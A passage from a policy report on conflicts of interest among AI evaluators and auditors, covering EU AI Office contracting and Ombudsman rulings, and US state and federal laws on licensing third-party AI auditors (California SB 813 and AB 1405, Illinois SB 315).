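That may be difficult, because governments rely on some of the same suppliers. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI to develop biological tests. SaferAI received a British contract of about £64,000 to review how AISI assesses risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* records that the contract was awarded without competition "for technical reasons". If SecureBio left an important skill out of its biological tests, the American and European results could agree and both be wrong.

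### The BlackRock precedent

The Commission's best-known dispute over a contractor's conflict of interest concerned banking rules, not AI. In 2019 it invited bids for a study of how EU banking rules should account for environmental and social risks. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, won the contract. It managed $7.4 trillion, including investments in banks and fossil fuel companies that the new rules could affect.

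BlackRock bid €280,000 for work the Commission had estimated to be worth €550,000. Quality counted for 70% of a bid's score and price for 30%. Under a common formula, the cheapest bid gets all 30 points for price and the others get proportionally fewer. A rival bidding €550,000 would get 15.3 points for price and would have to outscore BlackRock by almost 15 points on quality to win.

The Commission questioned the low price, asking whether BlackRock received state aid, obeyed environmental and labour laws, and charged other public clients similar amounts. These questions can expose a bidder that undercuts its rivals unfairly. But the European Ombudsman (2020), then Emily O'Reilly, thought they did not address the main risk, which was that a company might accept little or no profit because the contract would let it influence the rules and learn how officials think.

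O'Reilly accepted that every bidder has some interest in the result, if only in impressing the client and winning more work. She distinguished this from a financial interest in the market the study might affect, which creates a clear risk of influencing the work.

The Commission replied that BlackRock invested on behalf of others, in both renewable energy and fossil fuels, and that the study was largely technical and only one of many sources for its policy. It also considered BlackRock's "information barrier" between its advisers and its investment managers a strength of the bid. O'Reilly was unconvinced. BlackRock gains when its clients' investments rise, and even a technical study leaves its writer some choice over what to include. The barrier might stop confidential documents from reaching the investment managers, but the advisers would still know what would benefit their employer, and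 staff could move between the two sides. Scale AI's promises of secrecy after the Meta deal are limited in the same way.

O'Reilly concluded that the Commission should have examined the conflict of interest far more rigorously, but the EU's procurement rules were too vague about such cases for her to find maladministration. Her ruling concerned the decision to hire BlackRock, so it is not evidence that BlackRock distorted the study.

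In August 2022 the Commission gave its staff clearer guidance. It defined "professional conflicting interests", explained when to reject a bidder, and told them to check whether a bidder's safeguards were adequate. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns about conflicts* (2023) welcomed these changes but warned that they would depend on officials thinking critically when applying them.

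That decision concerned a study of EU merger policy, for which the Commission had hired a consultancy that had also helped large companies seek approval for mergers. The Commission defended its choice when a campaign group complained. Two months after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission ended the contract because people might see the study as biased. It was evidently able to act on a conflict of interest after signing a contract, but here it did so only under outside pressure.

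### The consultants hired for the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code of Practice. To support the process, it hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the three contractors' ties to the companies that the Code would cover.

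Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working on the Code. Accenture, which sells services based on large technology companies' AI, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

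Wavestone and Accenture earn money when companies adopt Microsoft's models, so strict rules on those models could reduce their business. CEPS has less reason to please any one company because a membership fee is €30,000, although losing all five companies at once would hurt it more.

The groups complained to the Ombudsman in June 2025 about Wavestone and Intellera. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups cited the BlackRock case and the Commission's tender, which barred contractors with conflicting interests that might harm their work. The comparison with BlackRock is fair on commercial interest, but the consultants' tasks were more modest. According to insiders, they managed communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

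Summaries can still be influential. Nearly 400 organisations took part. If each had sent ten pages per round of comments, the 13 experts would have had almost 4,000 pages to read each time, and they would have relied heavily on whoever summarised them. A consultant could weaken an objection, perhaps unintentionally, by giving it one line among dozens.

No evidence has emerged that the consultants did this. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk for developers to consider, and the third draft made it optional. But the developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, so they didn't need a consultant to pass on their views. To prove regulatory capture through the consultants, somebody would have to compare the original comments with the summaries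 and show that the summaries left out criticism of the developers. The Commission could make this comparison possible by publishing both.

The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published their investigation. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports the groups' claim that it had not answered their follow-up questions either. The Commission denied a separate accusation that developers had better access to the drafting than other participants. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, but that it would be important to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

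That question remains open. In spring 2026 the current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None was about the consultants; one concerned transparency in the AI Act's technical standards and another gaps between the Act and the Code.

Similar disputes have continued. In July 2026 campaigners objected to the Commission's hydrogen-related contracts with a consultancy (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Transparency International EU submits conflict-of-interest complaint to European Commission*). In September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment of the Commission's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, whose outside positions had raised concerns about conflicts of interest (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry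 into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

### What to build and what to buy

The AI Office's tender avoids the issuer-pays conflict because the office chooses and pays the contractors, but the office still depends on their skill. If its staff can't tell a good biological test from a poor one, they will have to trust the contractor that wrote it.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe four ways to produce a test. A government can develop it alone, work with a contractor, give a grant to an outside group, or leave the work to an AI company. They propose nine criteria and a two-step process for identifying which developers are capable of making a particular test and which are suitable. An AI company might have the best engineers for testing its own model but be unsuitable because of its conflict of interest. They also note that developing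 a test can be hard to separate from carrying it out.

By this reasoning, the AI Office would do better to buy specialist content and large uplift studies, since it may need a virologist for only a few weeks a year and an uplift study only occasionally.

Officials who must answer for their decisions should set the thresholds, because doing so means deciding how much risk the public should accept. Suppose a model correctly answers 55% of the questions in a dangerous field. If the threshold is 50%, the AI Office has grounds to act, and if it is 60%, the office may do nothing. Contractors can explain what a score means in practice, but the tender has them produce the thresholds together with the AI Office, so the office should at least record its own reasons for each one.

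The office should also be able to run the routine tests itself. Staff who run them will notice ambiguous questions and faulty scoring, and they can repeat a contractor's test before using the result against a developer. Outside scientists could help review the methods. The European Commission (2025) sought 60 independent experts for a scientific panel to support enforcement. It appoints the panel's members as individuals.

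The AI Office has started to recruit more people with these skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 posts for 2027, including technology specialists who will develop benchmarks and run evaluations. If each post cost €90,000 a year, an illustrative figure, all 40 would cost €3.6 million a year, compared with about €3 million a year for the whole tender. But the posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the new staff could not take over all the contractors' technical work.

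The posts depend on future budgets, and the Commission may postpone or cancel them. Initial contracts last one year and can be extended to six years at most. A specialist could spend years learning how the tests work and then have to leave, possibly for a developer that pays much better. Someone hired in mid-2027 would have about 18 months to learn from Technopolis before its project ends. The office's own staff should repeat the contractors' tests during that time, because a written manual rarely covers everything that can go wrong.

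National regulators, which enforce other parts of the Act, may find it harder to recruit. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, said in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in industry. If the AI Office shares its tests and training with these regulators, they will have less need to hire their own consultants.

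The AI Office is also working on rules for evaluators that developers hire under the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. Yet the same organisation could work for both a developer and the Commission, and a rule applied to each contract separately might miss the conflict of interest.

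Applicants for the workshop had to show experience in evaluating models or a record of influential work on the subject. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the problem, but many of them will work for organisations that the requirements would cover and that could gain from a rule that keeps newcomers out. The AI Office could let newcomers qualify by reproducing a known result under supervision, which would test their competence without requiring past work for a developer.

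## US laws that create a market of AI auditors

American lawmakers have mostly preferred to let AI companies hire their own auditors, while the government decides who may do the audits. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, hires testers itself. In 2026, California, Illinois and Virginia each passed a law on outside AI auditors, and two members of Congress drafted a federal version.

### The case for licensed private regulators

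*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the best argument for such a market, developing an idea the pair first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies these private regulators would oversee.

They think current approaches fail in two ways. Legislatures and agencies cannot translate laws into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Governments therefore hand the job to industry standards bodies, where private experts end up deciding questions of values for which voters should be able to hold someone accountable. One of their examples is the ISO/IEC report on measuring bias, which offers statistical formulas for a question that courts decide by weighing evidence and precedent.

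Their alternative has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. The government requires every company in the field to hire a licensed regulator. The company can choose which one, and can switch.
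4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. The government may authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

A private regulator could do much more than audit. One that oversees self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from its clients' vehicles, train a model to spot risky driving, and require the manufacturers to fix it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies will ever invent such tools, because government engineers lack the incentive and the financial backing to take the risk. A market guaranteed by law would attract investors. A regulator licensed in several countries could also let its clients follow one set of methods in all of them, while each country kept its own goals.

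One risk is that companies will hire whichever regulator asks least of them, and the others will have to relax their rules to keep their clients. Hadfield and Clark argue that licensing would prevent this, because every regulator must achieve the same outcome and a lenient one would fail and lose its licence. Regulators would therefore compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public. The government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated.

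Proponents of licensing private AI auditors acknowledge that it depends on effective government oversight, and they cite two cases where that oversight failed. Before 2008, credit rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision was badly underfunded. Licensing would require technical experts in government and politicians willing to revoke a licence.

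Their answer is convincing where failures are common. Suppose cars overseen by a careful regulator have 200 crashes in a year, and cars overseen by a lax one have 260 over the same distance. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the government could act on it. Now suppose each regulator approves 50 frontier models. Each model approved by the careful regulator has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each model approved by the lax one has a 2% chance. The lax regulator then has a 36% chance of seeing no disasters, while the careful one has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. The government could not tell from results alone which licence to revoke, and waiting for clearer results would mean letting the harm happen first.

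Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models is the risk that someone will use one to make a biological weapon. The required outcome would be "high confidence" that a model can resist the best available attempts to get such help from it. A government panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and assess each testing firm's methods. That is sensible, but the panel would be judging methods rather than measuring an outcome, so the scheme would rely on the same scarce expertise it was meant to reduce the need for. The market may also be too small. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers would struggle to support several competing regulators, and there are not many more frontier developers than that.

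### SB 813 as first proposed

California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, originally proposed a voluntary scheme for certifying AI models and applications. The state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to issue the certificates. The reward for certification would have been a legal defence if the product later injured somebody or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional.

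This defence would also have protected companies that used the developer's system. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that puts a certified system into its self-driving cars despite noticing serious safety problems. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the car company or the developer liable, and the certifier could at most have lost its designation.

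Such a reward would have worsened the conflict of interest in an issuer-pays arrangement. If a developer expected to pay $20 million a year in injury claims, a certificate would have been worth nearly that much to it, whether or not its product was safe. It could have paid a lenient certifier a large fee and still saved money. For this reason, the committee warned of a "race to the bottom."

Hadfield and Clark's answer would not have worked here, because the bill gave the Attorney General no outcome to measure. The Attorney General would have judged each applicant's plan without being able to modify it, and then relied largely on the certifier's own annual reports. Applicants would also have audited their own independence from the AI industry, including their board and funding. The bill also required the Attorney General to designate at least one organisation.

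Fathom, the outside organisation that promoted the bill as its sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill wrote that perhaps nobody in the United States except Fathom could meet its requirements.

The case for some legal protection was reasonable. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supports rewarding developers who make a genuine, documented effort to meet independent standards, as an alternative to heavier regulation. Without a reward, developers might not join a voluntary scheme. But the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. The extra protection would therefore have mattered most to a company whose certifier had set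 a poor standard.

McNerney agreed to amend the bill at that stage. Certification would now create only a "rebuttable presumption", meaning a court would assume the developer took due care until somebody presented evidence that it did not. The presumption would protect only developers, and the Attorney General would write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

The bill then changed several more times. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that a later version dropped the presumption and the Attorney General's role. A state commission would designate what the bill now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom still backed the January version, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June the bill gave the commission seven members and the job of writing two sets of audit standards,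 one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for best practice. The Legislature also removed the commission before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

### What the signed law leaves out

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the final text. It has little in common with the first version:

| Subject | Bill of March 2025 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
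| Who designates the private body | Attorney General, who must designate at least one | Government Operations Agency, with no minimum |
| What the body does | Certifies AI models and applications | Assesses their risks, with no duty to certify |
| Effect on an injury claim | A defence, except for intentional misconduct | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| Independence | The applicant audits itself | The agency develops criteria, and payment cannot depend on results |
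| Risks to cover | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and models acting or escaping on their own | None named |
| Incidents | The plan must get developers to report them to the certifier | No such requirement |
| Reasons for removal | Include significant harm by a certified product | Include conflicts of interest, false statements and security lapses |
| Length of designation | Three years | No fixed term |

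Removing the legal defence is the biggest improvement. A company can still show a court that it had an audit, but the Consumer Attorneys said courts already allowed something close to that. The law also makes clear that no company has to hire an IVO.

Some useful duties disappeared along with the defence. The first bill would have required certifiers to withdraw certificates from products that no longer met their requirements, protect whistleblowers at the companies they certified, and collect incident reports. Without the benefit of the defence, companies would have had little reason to volunteer for these duties.

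The final law keeps the issuer-pays model. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO still has a reason to please the company so that it is hired again next year. In the first section's calculation, an honest finding is expensive because it puts those future fees at risk.

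The law also lacks the part of Hadfield and Clark's model that was meant to deal with this. The criteria for IVOs cover their staff, methods and independence. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding, but the report need not include any findings, so the agency might not learn that an IVO had approved every system it examined. The agency can develop procedures for removing an IVO that misrepresents something in an audit report, but the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests, as the colleges did in the Gujarat trial.

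The assessed companies will help shape the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write a rule that suits only itself, but it is a weaker safeguard against interests they all share, such as keeping audits short.

#### Fathom's influence

Fathom promoted SB 813, a bill that required the state to choose at least one certifier, while hoping to become one itself. By Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, the 2025 bill is good evidence of a private interest at work. But the signed law does little to show that this interest prevailed, because legislators removed the provisions that would have helped a certifier most: the legal defence that made certificates valuable, the self-audit, and the guarantee that the state would choose a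 certifier.

Fathom kept sponsoring the bill after the liability protection was removed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), so it evidently wanted more than that protection. It could still benefit from becoming an IVO, though designation is now worth much less. The Senate committee had disclosed Fathom's ambition to become one on the first page of its analysis, so opponents could use it against the bill. By contrast, many of the relationships described in earlier sections came to light only after somebody investigated.

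### A register of auditors

AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is the companion law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), by 1 January 2029 the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors, funded by annual fees. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. People can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

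A registered auditor cannot look for, negotiate or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also cannot audit a company if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. In METR's recent case, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it. The ban on job talks would have prohibited this if the law had been in force and had covered that work.

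SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That definition would cover a firm that verifies whether a developer follows its published safety plan, but it may not cover a laboratory that tests whether the developer's model can help with a cyberattack. California could end up with stricter conflict-of-interest rules for people who review a company's procedures than for people who test its models.

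The rules on changing jobs were stricter in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a version of the bill that barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the signed law mentions neither ban. An auditor could apparently apply for a job at a company right after auditing it, and one who planned to would have a reason to be lenient. The general rule on relationships might cover some former employees, but the agency would have to argue each case.

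State-licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's rules on independence and reporting, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the board investigates. This avoids two sets of rules for the same firm, but firms competing for the same audit may answer to different bodies, and the board's experience is in financial statements.

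Audit firms supported both laws. Eticas, which sells audits of hiring software, is listed as a supporter of SB 813, and BABL AI reports that its chief executive testified in favour of AB 1405. A register could bring such firms customers, and its fees might discourage the smallest newcomers. But Bauer-Kahan sponsored AB 1405 herself, and a public list with a complaints procedure is easy to justify whether or not audit firms profit from it.

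### Audits before standards

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations objected to AB 1405 in a letter, arguing that the present system of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". They wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough people to do complicated work. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, face legal consequences for misconduct and produce reports that investors and courts could rely on.

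New York City's bias auditors published ratios that are impossible under the law's definition. Without agreed criteria, an auditor can also choose an undemanding method and please a client without lying.

The objection is weaker as an argument against AB 1405, because the register begins to provide much of what the Chamber asked for. It is also in tension with the trade groups' position on SB 813. When that bill would have created a commission to write standards, the Chamber opposed it unless amended, arguing that seven people could not master every industry that uses AI. TechNet, one of the associations behind the letter, opposed it outright and complained of a growing patchwork of state rules. Both points have some merit, but the groups were opposing a body that would have written standards while also objecting to audits because there were no standards.

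Their second objection did more to change the law, which now omits the commission and requires the Government Operations Agency to "identify and consider" existing standards. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria, and may have better standards to draw on by then, including the evaluators' own AEF-1. If it doesn't, it could designate experts in a method that nobody has agreed on.

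California also lacks customers for these auditors. The Assembly committee found in July 2026 that, despite many attempts, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in the state. Legislators had removed such requirements from several bills, including SB 53, California's law on frontier developers' safety plans. Bills that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots were still pending. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework.

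A company might still hire an IVO to reassure its customers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI also welcomed the laws but preferred that Congress require assessments nationally.

### Illinois requires the audit and leaves the auditor unlicensed

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Governor JB Pritzker has signed it, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

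The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, which is more than most evaluators have been able to negotiate. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the developer publishes a summary for the public.

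But the developer chooses the auditor, and the Assembly committee's account of the law doesn't mention any licence that the auditor must hold or could lose. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Chamber had just described these standards as missing for AI. Disclosing a conflict of interest also doesn't remove it, so an auditor that gets half its income from the developer could disclose this and still do the audit.

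If six developers exceed the revenue threshold and three firms audit two each, a firm that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. An accounting firm with hundreds of other clients could absorb that loss more easily than a small AI specialist, though the specialist may be the one able to notice that a safety test was badly designed.

The audit also covers only whether a developer has complied with the Act, including whether it follows its own plan. If the plan commits the developer to weak tests and the developer runs them faithfully, the auditor may have nothing to report. The state can still learn whether a developer breaks its own promises, which would be a bad sign, but a clean audit would not mean that the model is safe.

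### Virginia, Congress and the White House

Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs, by an existing agency or a new one, and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 and thinks Virginia could be a good place for IVO start-ups because it has many technology firms near Washington. These start-ups would benefit Virginia, which gives the state its own interest in attracting them. If IVOs could work nationally under a licence from any one state, a state that wanted to attract them might make its licence easy to get.

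The most comprehensive federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, and receive their results. It could also suspend or revoke their licences and refer problems to the Attorney General or another federal agency.

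The draft comes much closer than the California law to what Hadfield and Clark had in mind, mainly because CAISI would see the findings. If one IVO reported far fewer problems than the others, officials could ask why. CAISI also has the skill to run some of the tests itself. An IVO would also assess whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor checks compliance. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the discussion draft has no legal force.

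| Measure | Does it require audits? | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who licenses and can remove the auditor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company | Government Operations Agency | The register and the criteria for IVOs |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Every year | The developer | No licensing body | A summary from the developer |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Twice a year | The developer | CAISI | Periodic reports on combined findings |
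| Virginia: HB 797 | No, it orders a study | Undecided | Possibly a state agency | Undecided |

The White House took a less formal approach, reaching an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. Desai of Schellman criticised the accord for not defining who counts as an independent auditor. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from a definition that favoured established assessors, but she is still right. Without a definition, a company could meet the accord's terms by using a consultant who also advises it on how to pass. California's criteria might eventually provide a definition, but not necessarily before 2028.

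As of December 2026, auditors of frontier models have a guaranteed market in Illinois, but no state licenses them. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the agency's criteria are due and two years before AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors begins. In the meantime, a developer could establish a working relationship with an auditor that no state has vetted.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed terms that would give auditors more independence. Developers would have to undergo evaluations by organisations with no financial interest in them. These organisations would publish their own reviews and say where they disagreed with the developer's risk assessment. Government money or a pooled fund would help pay for the evaluations. None of the three state laws includes such a fund. Illinois's law comes closest to the proposal on publication, but the summary comes from the developer rather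 than the auditor.

### Whom the audits protect

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

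Audits under Illinois's law are the most likely to miss an important danger, because auditors start from the developer's own plan. If the developer overlooked a risk, an auditor can find that it followed the plan perfectly and still miss that risk. The federal draft would partly correct this by having IVOs judge the plan itself. California's law lets an IVO look for any risk but doesn't require it to look for specific ones.

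The Illinois audits also focus on catastrophes, which is defensible for a law about frontier models but leaves out harms that are already common. TechEquity Action, a supporter of AB 1405, cited automated systems with error rates above 90% that had affected people's unemployment benefits and health insurance. A state agency or insurer could buy such a system from a firm far below the $500 million threshold. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 would require an audit of the system, although an auditor that checked it against California law would have to register starting in 2029.

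California's first version of SB 813 is the clearest example of protecting companies more than the public, since victims would have borne the losses from a certifier's mistakes. The signed law avoids that, but it still lets a company hire an IVO, receive a bad report and keep it private, much as employers in New York City could with their bias audits. Requiring every IVO to tell the agency which audits it has started and what it concluded would reveal missing reports without exposing trade secrets to the public.
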